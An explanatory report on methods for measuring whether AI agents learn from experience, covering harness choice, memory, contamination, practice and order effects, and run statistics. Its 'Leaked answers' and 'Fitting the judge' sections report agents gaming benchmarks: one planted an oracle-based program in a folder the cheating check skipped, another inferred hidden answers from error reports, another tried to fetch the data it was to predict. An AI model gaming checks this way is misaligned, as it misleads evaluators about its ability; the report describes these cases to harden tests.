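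On 454 business tasks, an agent with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2%, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools marked as necessary for each task. With the full catalogue, it used almost three times as many tokens. A larger catalogue can raise the average pass rate while making the agent less reliable on some tasks it used to solve.

On the business tasks, when the system failed a task it had previously solved, the lead agent had more often stopped calling a specialist that had contributed to the earlier success than been distracted by a new one.

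Ke and colleagues also tested agents that carried experience from stage to stage. On the business tasks with growing tools, the best memory method, which organised its memories, raised the pass rate from 30.2% without memory to 38.6%. Keeping raw records of all past work raised it to only 33.0%. Adding full tool descriptions to another memory method reduced its pass rate from 36.9% to 30.3%, about the same as having no memory. On the harder set, most methods did no better than the agent without memory.

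Keeping old abilities sometimes conflicted with acquiring new ones. On the harder set with growing tools, GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's standing instructions in response to feedback, improved performance on earlier tasks. But its forward transfer, measured here on newly introduced tasks, was −28.5%, a problem that an evaluator checking only for forgetting would have missed.

The website for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* recommends checking whether stored lessons still hold each time the harness changes. The benchmark never removes or alters a tool, so it can't test the most obvious case, a note about a tool that no longer exists. It shows that anyone who adds tools during a long test should also run a system without memory at each stage. Otherwise, losses caused by the larger harness will look like forgetting caused by learning.

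### Updated weights

Researchers usually use different benchmarks for methods that change a model's weights than for notes and retrieval. One such method, test-time training, adjusts the weights during the test, using the task's material or practice examples based on it. In a similar experiment described earlier, a model edited its own weights. Every session began with the original weights, so the experiment measured the effect of one update and not whether several updates accumulate.

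Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and extra help, such as a worked example, while the student is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. The aim is for the model to do without the extra help what it could previously do only with that help in its context.

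*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies this to learning from demonstrations. According to *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the method causes less catastrophic forgetting than standard fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on example answers. *Language Models Need Sleep* also describes a version closer to an agent's work. It extracts lessons from records of past interactions, trains them into the weights and repeats the process.

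Other researchers are more cautious. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out that the variants give the teacher different kinds of help, such as correct answers or error messages, so success with one does not show that another will work. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares a variant that learns from feedback with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. It calls self-distillation a "powerful yet fragile training signal" and warns that the method does not automatically share reinforcement learning's tendency to make small, conservative changes.

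Sparse memory fine-tuning limits forgetting by changing only a small part of the network. The model has layers with many memory slots, and training updates only the slots most relevant to the new material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested this on factual questions and found a better balance of learning and forgetting than with LoRA or training all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added the layers to existing models and also tested unrelated abilities. Training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the sparse method, the model learned quickly and forgot little.

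These comparisons are between ways of training. The 2025 paper acknowledges that retrieval, which does not change the model's weights, is the natural solution today for factual questions, but presents its method as a step towards broader learning. Few studies test training and retrieval on the same benchmark. The Synapse experiment described earlier is a partial exception, and it found that searching a database worked better than training for exact figures.

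One reason is that researchers can add notes to a commercial model through its public interface but usually can't retrain its weights as they choose. Hu and colleagues focused on text and databases partly because memory in the weights is still mostly a research method and is typically less capable than memory systems built on commercial models. If a small open model with updated weights lost to a large commercial model with notes, researchers would learn little about the two kinds of memory.

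The usual tests also suit different methods. Training often needs many examples, while a task stream may offer only a few dozen episodes. Researchers who change the weights check for damage to unrelated abilities. Those who study notes seldom do, although irrelevant notes can also cause harm. A fair comparison would give one open model the same stream of experience under three conditions: writing notes, training its weights, and doing both. Each condition would have the same computing budget and be tested on later tasks, old tasks and unrelated abilities. The main question would be whether trained weights help with skills that are hard to write down, as Patel's saxophone analogy implies.

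### A common harness or each provider's own

A common, minimal harness gives every model the same tools and the same room for notes, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for this reason, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. Outsiders can also inspect and rerun a simple public harness, whereas a provider's own features may be hidden and may change without notice.

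But equal conditions can still favour one model. On EBR-bench, a common threshold of 250,000 tokens would have lowered Fable 5's score by almost 12 points, and a common high threshold would have lowered GPT-5.5's by more than 13. Developers may also train a model to work with their own context features, so a minimal harness removes something the model relies on. Astra's score of 62.7% is a fair measure of how well it plays with only its own notes, but it is far below what a customer using OpenAI's features would get.

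Using each provider's own methods, as Epoch AI does for compaction, has a drawback too, because a higher score might come from either a better model or better software around it (the harness). Providers also have an incentive to tune their harness to a well-known benchmark, which could raise the score without helping customers with other work.

ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labeled. This is the best solution when an evaluator can afford it, because researchers comparing models and companies choosing a product need different figures. An evaluator who can afford only one should use the common harness for a study of models and the provider's harness for a buyer's guide.

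Measuring learning also requires comparing the run with experience to a fresh-start run in the same harness. Suppose a model scores 40 from a fresh start and 50 with experience in a minimal harness, but 70 from a fresh start and 72 with experience in its provider's harness. The provider's harness makes the model much more useful, but the model gains less from experience there. Comparing the 72 with the 40 would attribute 32 points to experience, when 30 of them came from changing the harness.

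## Ruling out knowledge from training

A fresh-start run in the same harness shows how much a system gains from experience during a test, but not where the gain comes from. The system may have worked out something new, or an early episode may have led it to recall something from training.

Suppose an agent plays a card game with an invented name but the same rules as an old regional game, which has a few strategy articles online. The agent plays the first round badly. In the second, an opponent makes a move that those articles discuss, and from then on the agent plays well. Experience raised its score, since without that move it would have kept playing badly. But the agent only learned which game it was playing, and already knew the strategy from training. An agent that had worked out the strategy for itself could probably also work one out for a game nobody has written about.

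Prior exposure can also hide learning. A model that already remembers the answers has a high fresh-start score and little room to improve. Contamination (training data that contained the test material) can therefore raise the measured gain if the model needs a cue to use what it remembers, or lower it if the model needs no cue.

### How training can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task shows little about a system's ability to learn unless we know how the system got that skill. Developers can produce skill by giving the system priors, which are whatever it knows before it starts, or experience of the task. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may be using a method its programmers supplied.

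His extreme case is a lookup table that stores the right action for every situation it has met and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. Such a table hardly generalises, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. A real case is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, much weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

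Chollet also distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to its developers. If an engineer studies a set of puzzles and writes a program to solve others like them, those other puzzles are new to the program, but its success mostly reflects the engineer's understanding. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

### The formula and its terms

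Chollet turns this into a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, each task contributes:

efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms in the fraction are defined relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining the starting system with the simplest behaviour that worked during practice.

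Suppose the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 of those bits, gets 500 from practice and has to supply the last 400 by generalising. System B starts with 800, gets 100 from practice and has to supply 100. If both end up equally skilled, their efficiencies differ only in the fraction:

A: 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.67

B: 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11

A test of final skill would rank A and B equally, but A is six times as efficient on Chollet's measure. B's prior knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalise.

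Nobody can calculate these terms exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is usually impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, choosing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and measuring how much experience each one needs to reach it.

Outsiders can't tell whether two commercial language models have similar priors, because developers keep their training data secret. A developer with full access to the data would still have to work out which documents help with a given task, and a manual for one database may well help a model use another. Epoch AI noted in its July report on EBR-bench that the limits of training data have become harder to know as companies put billions of dollars' worth of data into their models.

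One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence can be reduced to this kind of efficiency but agrees that efficiency is one sign of it, which is all that a test of learning relies on.

### What each control removes

Since evaluators can't measure prior knowledge directly, they try to make it useless, or at least equal across the systems they compare.

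| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure tasks | Most direct knowledge of the task | Rare documents and related tasks |
| Disguised names | Answers that depend on recognising a name | The familiar structure underneath |
| Invented or altered rules and facts | Memorised answers | Practice with rules of the same kind |
| Generated environments | Memory of particular cases | Practice with the same generator |
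| Material newer than the training data | Exposure to that exact text | Older versions and close relatives |
| Private test sets | Public copies of the questions | Practice on public tasks of the same type |
| Matching systems on first attempts | Differences in starting scores | Differences in how well training prepared them to learn |
| Subtracting a fresh-start run | What a system can do without test experience | A head start in learning |

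Obscurity, which EBR-bench relies on, is the least certain of these because it depends on a guess about the training data. An evaluator can ask the model about the game before the test, but a wrong answer doesn't rule out knowledge from training, which might appear only after a cue, as with the regional card game.

Disguising material can block recall. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team rewrote public documents by changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and reordering lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document. After the team rewrote the standard, the model's score without the document fell almost to zero.

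This was a single check, and it covers only part of the problem. Once the names and numbers change, the remembered answers are wrong, so the score has to fall. But the model may still understand how the original standard works, in which case it only has to notice what changed when it reads the rewritten version, while a model that had never seen the original would have to learn all of it. The disguised database in Continual Learning Bench has the same limitation, because a model that knows what product reviews usually contain can guess what many of the columns mean.

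Generated environments, such as the games in *EdgeBench*, give every run a new layout. Chollet objects to tests whose level generator is available to developers, because they can use it to produce as much training data as they like. New levels of a familiar game also test a narrower ability than a new game does.

Recent material helps rule out knowledge from training only for a while. The AllSpark Team preferred documents from the previous six months, but a later model may have been trained on all of them. A new document can also repeat a lot of old material, as when the latest edition of a technical standard keeps most of the previous one.

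Private test sets stay useful longer. In the original version of ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, 200 of the 1,000 tasks were private. ByteDance Seed has kept 83 of the 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* unpublished. If later models improve much more on the 51 public tasks than on the private ones, training on the public tasks is a likely cause. The comparison would also need scores from models that predate publication, to show how the two groups of tasks already differed.

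### Invented and altered material in CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, gives models long texts containing unfamiliar knowledge (invented, altered or rare) and sets tasks that depend on it. In one kind of task, the model decides legal cases under the laws of a fictional country. There are 1,899 tasks on 500 texts, and specialists spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. The model learns by reading within one conversation, so CL-bench doesn't test whether the model keeps what it learned after a reset.

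Altered material has an advantage over wholly invented material, because a wrong answer can reveal that the model relied on its training. Suppose a text describes chess with one change, that bishops move like knights. A model that has learned from the text will move the bishop in an L shape, and one that relies on its training will move it diagonally. In CL-bench, more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring something in the text, but that figure doesn't measure how often models relied on training instead, since a model can also overlook a line.

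To check that the tasks depend on the texts, Dou and colleagues tested a model without the texts, and it solved under 1% of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring is so strict. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average. If a model had a 70% chance of meeting each criterion from memory, independently of the others, it would still solve only about 0.3% of the tasks (0.7^16.6).

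Some criteria concern public facts. One example from Dou and colleagues requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as stated in a source. It would be better to report the share of criteria that a model meets without the text. The AllSpark Team did this for its own practice questions. It kept a question only if a model met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points. Nearly a third of the questions failed this check at first, though some probably failed because they were too hard even with the document.

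Missing information probably doesn't explain many of the models' failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its text, and found only 0.4% that a reader couldn't derive from them. Most of the rest were too short to judge.

In February 2026, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models did worst on tasks that required them to find laws in data or work within a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. Those tasks most resemble the discovery of hidden structure that task streams require. The strict scoring also lowers these results, because a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

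The latest scores are only slightly higher. In late September, *Learning to Learn from Context* listed Hy4-preview at 27.6% and Kimi K3 at 27.0%. Its results table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current score may be higher.

Hy4-preview also appears to come from Tencent, whose Hunyuan team created CL-bench with researchers at Fudan University. Dou and colleagues stated that the benchmark's data could not have leaked into Tencent's earlier model, HY 2.0, because that model came out before they had finished the data. This reasoning doesn't apply to Hy4-preview, which came out later. Nothing suggests that Tencent trained Hy4-preview on the tasks, but outsiders can't check.

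### What subtraction leaves in

If the material is invented, a model can't recall the answers from training, but it may still have had a lot of practice at finding answers of that kind. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the knowledge in their tasks as new but the reasoning as something the model brings to them.

Asawa and colleagues designed their gain measure to separate learning from existing ability by subtracting the fresh-start score. The subtraction removes what a system could already do, but how much an experience helps a system still depends on what it already knows.

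Suppose two systems play a new game 11 times. System A has trained on hundreds of games of eight kinds, including this kind. System B has never played anything similar. Both score 20 on the first attempt, because A doesn't yet know which kind of game this is and B knows nothing about it. Both then see the same hint. A can use it to identify the kind of game, but B learns little from it and needs ten attempts to work out the rules.

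| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 74.5 |
| System B | 20 | 26 | 32 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

From a fresh start, both would score 20 every time. Subtracting this gives A an average gain of 54.5 and B a gain of 30, so A appears to be a far better learner. But A only needed enough information from the game to pick one of eight equally likely kinds, which takes three yes-or-no answers, while B had to work out everything else as well. In Chollet's terms, A had much larger priors, and the fresh-start score didn't show them because A couldn't use them until it had a cue.

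Matching systems on their first attempts fails for the same reason, since A and B match perfectly. This problem affects the 18 matched tasks that *EdgeBench* uses to compare learning speeds, because developers may have given the newer models more practice on that kind of work.

With an open model, researchers could directly measure how much knowledge from training helps. They would train one copy on similar games and another for equally long on unrelated material, then give both the same new game. With a closed model, they could compare its gains on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of game, but they would have to guess which kinds its training had covered.

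### Whether a head start is a flaw

One view is that A's advantage spoils the test. A's score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether a system can learn things its developers never prepared it for. If the next game belongs to none of the eight kinds, A may learn it no faster than B. Developers could also keep raising the system's score by training it on more kinds of game, without making it any better at learning something really new.

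The other view is that a head start is part of the ability to learn. A nurse who has worked in six hospitals will probably learn the record system in a seventh much faster than a new nurse would. An employer judging how quickly the nurse learns would not subtract the benefit of those six jobs. Past learning should make later learning easier, and a system that did not benefit this way would be a poor learner.

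Chollet partly supports each side. He wants tests to control for knowledge about the world, but he counts built-in assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence. He also admits that the line between the two is subjective, because knowledge helps a system acquire skills. A may have learned in training the rules of eight kinds of game, which is knowledge, and the habit of finding out early which rules apply, which is a way of learning.

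The AllSpark Team's main experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. The team used its rewritten documents to train a model with 35 billion weights. The model learned first from another model's worked answers, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for each criterion it met.

| Test | Before training | After worked answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | 13.7 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
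| AA-LCR (long documents) | 62.6 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 57.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 47.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

The first stage favours the view that a head start can be a real ability. Scores rose even on visual puzzles, which look nothing like the training documents, while factual recall got slightly worse, so the model evidently hadn't just picked up more facts. The second stage fits the other view better, because the CL-bench score rose a little further while the puzzle score lost most of its gain.

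Even the first stage doesn't establish that the model became a better learner. The worked answers came from Qwen3.8-2.4T, a model almost 70 times as large, and included its full reasoning, so the smaller model may have learned to reason better in general. To test this, the team could have trained another copy of the smaller model on the larger model's answers to questions that need no document. If that copy had improved as much, practice at learning from documents would not explain the gains.

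Whether an evaluator should object to a head start from training depends on what they want to claim. A company that needs bookkeeping done loses nothing if its agent learns each client's accounts quickly because it has practiced on other accounts. But to claim that a system can learn unfamiliar work in general, an evaluator needs evidence from tasks unlike those its developers trained it on. Evaluators also need such evidence to assess whether a system could acquire a dangerous skill after release. Epoch AI gives this possibility as one reason to test learning.

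### Contamination and practice after publication

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming tests, and reported that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. Researchers reuse such problems in task streams that test learning. A model that remembers a repair may make it from a fresh start, which would lower its gain. If it remembers the repair only after an earlier task has shown it the relevant file, its gain would rise.

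CL-bench carries the same risk. Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a page that tracks its results, describes the knowledge in the tasks as deliberately absent from pre-training. The material was chosen with that aim, but models trained after publication may have trained on it. Anyone can download the tasks from Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*, along with the scoring criteria, which contain much of what a correct answer needs.

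Developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, but a benchmark can lose its novelty even if they remove every one. Once it is published, developers can see what kind of task it contains and produce thousands of similar ones. The AllSpark Team collected documents for 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject categories and turned them into 9,625 practice questions without human annotators. During reinforcement learning, it graded answers with instructions copied word for word from CL-bench's evaluation. *Context-CoT* (2026) also trained small models on synthetic tasks of this kind and tested them on CL-bench.

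Dou and colleagues themselves recommend training on texts with unfamiliar knowledge, and a model that uses documents better is more useful, so such training isn't cheating. But it changes what the score means. After its training, the AllSpark Team's model scored 24.6%, slightly more than the 23.9% of the much larger model that had taught it. The smaller model had been trained for this kind of test, so we can't conclude that the two are equally good at learning from unfamiliar texts in general.

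Training on similar tasks undermines a test of learning more than a test of skill. If a developer trains a model on thousands of programming tasks, a programming test with new questions still measures how well it programs. But a learning test is meant to measure how a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and training on similar ones makes them familiar. Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would raise scores on EBR-bench and similar games, and guessed in July that companies hadn't made this a priority. If they have since, outsiders would struggle to tell the resulting improvement from better learning.

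Evaluators can make a benchmark harder to train for by keeping whole kinds of task private, as well as individual questions. Suppose a benchmark publishes six kinds of game and keeps two others secret, and models from before publication gain equally on both groups. If a later model gains 30 points on the published kinds and 10 on the secret ones, the 20-point difference is a rough estimate of how much practice on the published kinds contributed. The 10-point gain is better evidence of how the model learns an unfamiliar game, although its developers might have trained it on something similar by chance.

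## Exposure, order and luck during a long test

Even if a system knows nothing about a test beforehand, it starts learning about the test with the first task. Its score may then rise because it has learned the test's quirks, found a leaked answer or had a lucky run, none of which would help it elsewhere. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers, because people who take the same test twice usually do better the second time.

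### Practice effects

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of practice effects, the improvements that come from retaking a test of cognitive ability. Across 134,436 people, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. People improved more if they also had coaching or if the second test was identical to the first. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) examined 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, whose scores rose from the first test to the second and again from the second to the third.

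The usual remedy is an alternate form, a second test with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, people gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average when they retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate form. New questions remove less than half of the gain, and almost none of it if they differ from the old ones only on the surface, such as in the names and numbers of a word problem. Making "new" tasks for an AI system by changing the names in old ones probably has the same weakness.

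*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three reasons people improve when retested. Their ability may have grown, something irrelevant to that ability may affect them less, or they may have learned skills that work only on that test. An agent that answers questions about a company's accounts could improve in all three ways. It might learn how the accounts work, which is what an employer would mostly care about, but also which answer format the scoring program accepts and that the questions never concern anything before 2020.

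Parallel versions of the tasks can help separate these. The final questions could cover the same accounts but come from a different author and require a different format, so that only knowledge of the accounts still helps. The two versions may not be equally hard, so half the runs should start with version A and finish with B, and the other half should do the reverse. If B is 5 points easier, the measured improvement will be 5 points too high in runs that finish with B and 5 points too low in runs that finish with A, and these errors cancel out in the average.

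### Solomon's four groups

A test can also change how much people benefit from what comes after it. Campbell and Stanley's 1963 text *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* gives the example of an audience that fills in a 100-item questionnaire about antisemitism just before watching a film against prejudice. Some people who would otherwise have watched it as a love story will notice its message, so the film may seem more persuasive than it would be for an audience that hadn't filled in the questionnaire.

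The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that measures this. It assigns people at random to four groups, shown here with invented scores:

| Group | Test before | Training | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and training | 40 | Yes | 70 |
| Test only | 40 | No | 48 |
| Training only | None | Yes | 60 |
| Neither | None | No | 40 |

Training alone adds 20 points (60 − 40), less than the 30-point rise among people who had both the first test and the training. Taking the first test alone adds 8 points (48 − 40), and the remaining 2 appear only when people have both. In Solomon's own study, spelling training instead helped less after a first test. Campbell and Stanley report that in most other studies, a first test either made no difference to how much training helped or reduced it similarly.

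They also warn that the design takes more than twice as much effort as using only the two groups that don't take a first test. Those two groups are enough to show whether the training worked, because random assignment already makes them comparable on average.

Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied, so an evaluator can compare copies that have had experience with copies that haven't. The evaluator saves the starting notes, files and context, fixes the model version, and starts as many copies as the budget allows. One set of copies works through the task stream, another set gets no experience, and both take the final test. If the evaluator also wants a starting score, the evaluator can test a spare copy and then delete it, so that the other copies don't see the questions before the final test.

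Unlike a person, a stored copy doesn't mature between tests, so the spare copy and the copies without experience should score about the same, even if they are tested a month apart. A large difference would suggest that somebody had changed the model or the test in the meantime.

All four groups are still useful if the evaluator wants to study the effect of the first test. For example, a company that gives its agent a monthly check may want to know whether the check helps the agent remember. Another group could work through an equally long stream of unrelated tasks. If that group improved as much as the group with the real stream, the benefit would come from general practice with the tools rather than from anything specific to the real stream.

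Identical copies soon diverge by chance, so each group needs several. An evaluator can't copy anything outside the harness, such as the customers of a real shop.

### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may look up the answers instead of working them out. In one *EdgeBench* task, which tested a stock-trading strategy on past data, an agent tried to search the web for the data it was supposed to predict, but failed because the harness had no network connection for that task. On EBR-bench, agents can read only approved reference files, while Epoch AI could only strongly encourage its human players to stay off the internet.

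An agent without network access can still cheat if it can reach the answers inside the test. The cheating check in another *EdgeBench* task skipped one folder, which the designers assumed would hold only their own code. During development, an agent noticed the exemption and put a program there that relied on an oracle, a ready source of correct answers. The program solved 82 of the 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, compared with 0.121 for the best legitimate submission. The designers then extended their checks to every folder an agent can write to.

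Shared storage can leak answers even when no agent tries to cheat. If five copies of an agent save notes to the same folder, a slower copy may read the answer to task 30 that a faster copy has just saved. The slower copy then gets credit for learning it didn't do. If the fresh-start agents can also read the folder, their scores rise, and the measured gain may be too small.

An evaluator can keep copies of a system separate by giving each one its own storage and deleting that storage after the run. To test the separation, the evaluator can put a unique, harmless phrase in one copy's notes and search the other copies' records for it.

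### Fitting the judge

Feedback from a judge can also leak information gradually. An extreme case is the *EdgeBench* agent that worked out hidden answers from more than 400 error reports. In another task, an agent had to program a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and an early version of the judge always tested programs on the same stretch of ground. One program scored 301.5 on that stretch but averaged about 12 over 100 others. *EdgeBench* now tests such programs on several hidden variations.

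Noise in the judge's scores can inflate the best result too. Suppose a judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an agent submits 100 versions that are all equally good. The highest score will be about 5 points above their true average.

Limits on submissions reduce this problem but may not remove it. The agent that reproduced the gravitational-wave analysis had to wait two minutes between submissions, which still allowed up to 360 in 12 hours. A safer method is to score the agent's final version once, on hidden test cases reserved for the end, and give no feedback. The learning curves published in *EdgeBench* use scores from the same judge that gives the agents feedback. This makes no difference for a machine-checked proof, which is either valid or not, but a program tuned to the judge's cases might do worse on new ones.

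### Changes during and after the test

A provider may update a model during a test and keep selling it under the same name. This is unlikely to matter in a 12-hour run but could easily affect one that lasts several months. The best control is to test a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change.

If no such version is available, the evaluator can test a group without the experience at the same time. Suppose agents with experience improve from 50 to 62 over three months, while new fresh-start agents score 50 at the beginning and 59 at the end. The update then accounts for 9 of the 12 points, and experience accounts for the other 3. The comparison works less well if the update affects the groups differently. For example, a new version might be better at using old notes, which would help only the agents that have some.

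Evaluators also change their own tests. In August, Epoch AI reworded its instructions to make clearer that agents must discover the objectives themselves, and a few days later it fixed a bug in the game. If an evaluator did the long runs before such changes and the short runs after, the learning score would also reflect the changes. Both kinds of run therefore need to use the same version of the test.

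Dropping crashed runs can also bias the comparison. Campbell and Stanley describe a similar problem in education, where researchers sometimes leave out pupils who missed the training sessions. The remaining pupils are healthier and more conscientious than the comparison group, which makes the training look better than it is. Campbell and Stanley prefer to keep everyone who took both tests, including those who skipped the training. With AI agents, a long history may make crashes more likely, so an evaluator who drops crashed runs may be comparing the luckiest experienced agents with all the fresh ones. Several *EdgeBench* results for GPT-5.4 come from fewer than three valid runs, partly because of service interruptions. An evaluator should publish the number of failed runs in each group, along with a second result that includes their scores up to the crash.

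The last kind of exposure happens after the test. Running a private test on a company's model means sending the questions to that company's computers. If the company keeps records of the test and later uses them to train the model's successor, the successor will have been trained on the test. An evaluator can ask the company to agree not to store the records or train on them, but outsiders can't easily verify that it complies.

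An evaluator can estimate how much exposure to a test raised scores by keeping a reserved version that has never been sent to any developer. Suppose the old model scored 40 on the used version and 42 on the reserved one, while its successor scores 70 and 60. The used version was 2 points harder for the old model but is 10 points easier for the new one. This 12-point shift is a rough estimate of how much exposure helped. The method works only once for each developer, because running the reserved version on a developer's hosted model exposes that version too.

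### Order effects

The order of tasks in a stream affects what an agent can learn and which lessons it has available for each task. In *LifeMem*, the same memory system scored several points higher when similar tasks were grouped than when they came in random order.

An agent can also overreact to recent results. Asawa and colleagues give an example from the furniture sales stream. After its forecast scored 0.945, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it next predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When that forecast scored 0.936, the agent decided it had underestimated demand and predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580 in four years. If an agent reacts this strongly to its latest result, its final beliefs will depend on which result came last.

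Researchers can average out some of these effects by shuffling tasks, but a shuffle may leave the larger order unchanged. Asawa and colleagues shuffle tasks only within each stretch of a stream. In poker, agents always face an opponent who calls every bet first, then an aggressive one, and later one who folds weak hands. An agent that does badly against the last of these may find that opponent difficult, or may still be using habits that worked against the aggressive one.

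Rotating the opponents would help separate these explanations. With opponents A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each opponent in each position once. But B never comes directly after C in these orders, so an evaluator who wants to know how one opponent affects play against the next needs all six orders. Both systems being compared should get the same orders and the same cards, so that a lucky arrangement helps both.

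Some task streams have only one sensible order. Repairs to a program have to follow its history, and a question about a changed database has to come after the change. The evaluator then can't tell whether a different order would have changed the result.

### Why runs count and tasks don't

Because an early lesson can affect every later task, the tasks in a run aren't independent evidence. Education researchers have the same problem when they assign whole classes to different teaching methods. Campbell and Stanley explain that the class average should then count as one observation, because pupils in a class share a teacher and a history. Treating each pupil as independent makes the margin of error too small.

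A standard formula shows how much evidence the tasks really provide:

effective number = number of scores / (1 + (tasks per run − 1) × correlation)

The correlation here measures how strongly scores within a run tend to rise and fall together. Five runs of 40 tasks produce 200 scores, but with a correlation of only 0.1, they give about as much information as 41 independent scores (200 / 4.9).

Results can vary widely between runs. Asawa and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 with the ACE memory method won an average of 143.5 big blinds at poker over five runs, with a standard error of 41.2. That implies a standard deviation between runs of about 92, even though each run used the same hands.

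Suppose an evaluator compares runs with and without experience, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two averages is

margin = t × 3 × √(2 / runs per group)

The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer runs. With 5 runs in each group, it is 2.31, which gives a margin of about 4.4 points. With 10 in each, it is 2.10 and the margin is about 2.8 points. A measured learning score of 2 would be within the margin in both cases, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the system had learned nothing.

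If the true learning score were 2, an evaluator comparing two groups of 5 runs would detect it only about one time in six. Whenever the evaluator did detect it, the measured score would be above 4.4, more than double the true score. The evaluator would need about 36 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Epoch AI now uses five runs per model on EBR-bench, down from ten. It has not published the spread between runs. If that spread were 3 points, the learning scores of 2 to 3 for several models would be within the margin of error, while the gain of 5 for Claude Opus 5.5 would be just outside it.

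Campbell and Stanley describe another test that suits small numbers of runs. It pools all the scores, repeatedly divides them into two groups at random, and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and an evaluator can now check them all instantly. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways. Even if every run with experience beat every run without it, 2 of the 20 divisions, or 10%, would give a difference that large in one direction or the other. A comparison with three runs per group can therefore never meet the usual 5% standard on this test.

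A common mistake is to test each group separately and then compare which results are significant. If one system gains 4 points and another gains 3, each with a margin of error of 3.5, only the first gain is clearly above zero. But the difference between the systems is 1 point with a margin of error of about 5, so there is no good evidence that either learns better.

### The top of Continual Learning Bench

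The same reasoning applies to the three systems with the highest rewards in Continual Learning Bench. Asawa and colleagues give these normalised gains:

| System | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 21.8 to 29.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 18.2 to 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 11.0 to 29.2 |

To get the margin of error for the difference between two systems, we square their individual margins, add them and take the square root. Sonnet 4.6 with full history leads Claude Code by 1.5 points, with a margin of 6.7, and GPT-5.4 by 5.3, with a margin of 9.8. Both leads are smaller than their margins, so either of the other two systems could be the better learner.

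The difference between two results can exceed its margin of error even when their intervals overlap. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% ± 4.1, so the top of its interval is 23.6, which overlaps with Sonnet's. But by these figures, Sonnet's lead of 5.9 points is slightly larger than its margin of error of 5.5.

The true margins of error are probably wider, because Asawa and colleagues ran each fresh-start test only once. They reason correctly that task order can't affect an agent without memory, but the model's random choices can still affect its results. For each stream, the standard error of the gain equals that of the reward, so it includes no uncertainty from the fresh-start run.

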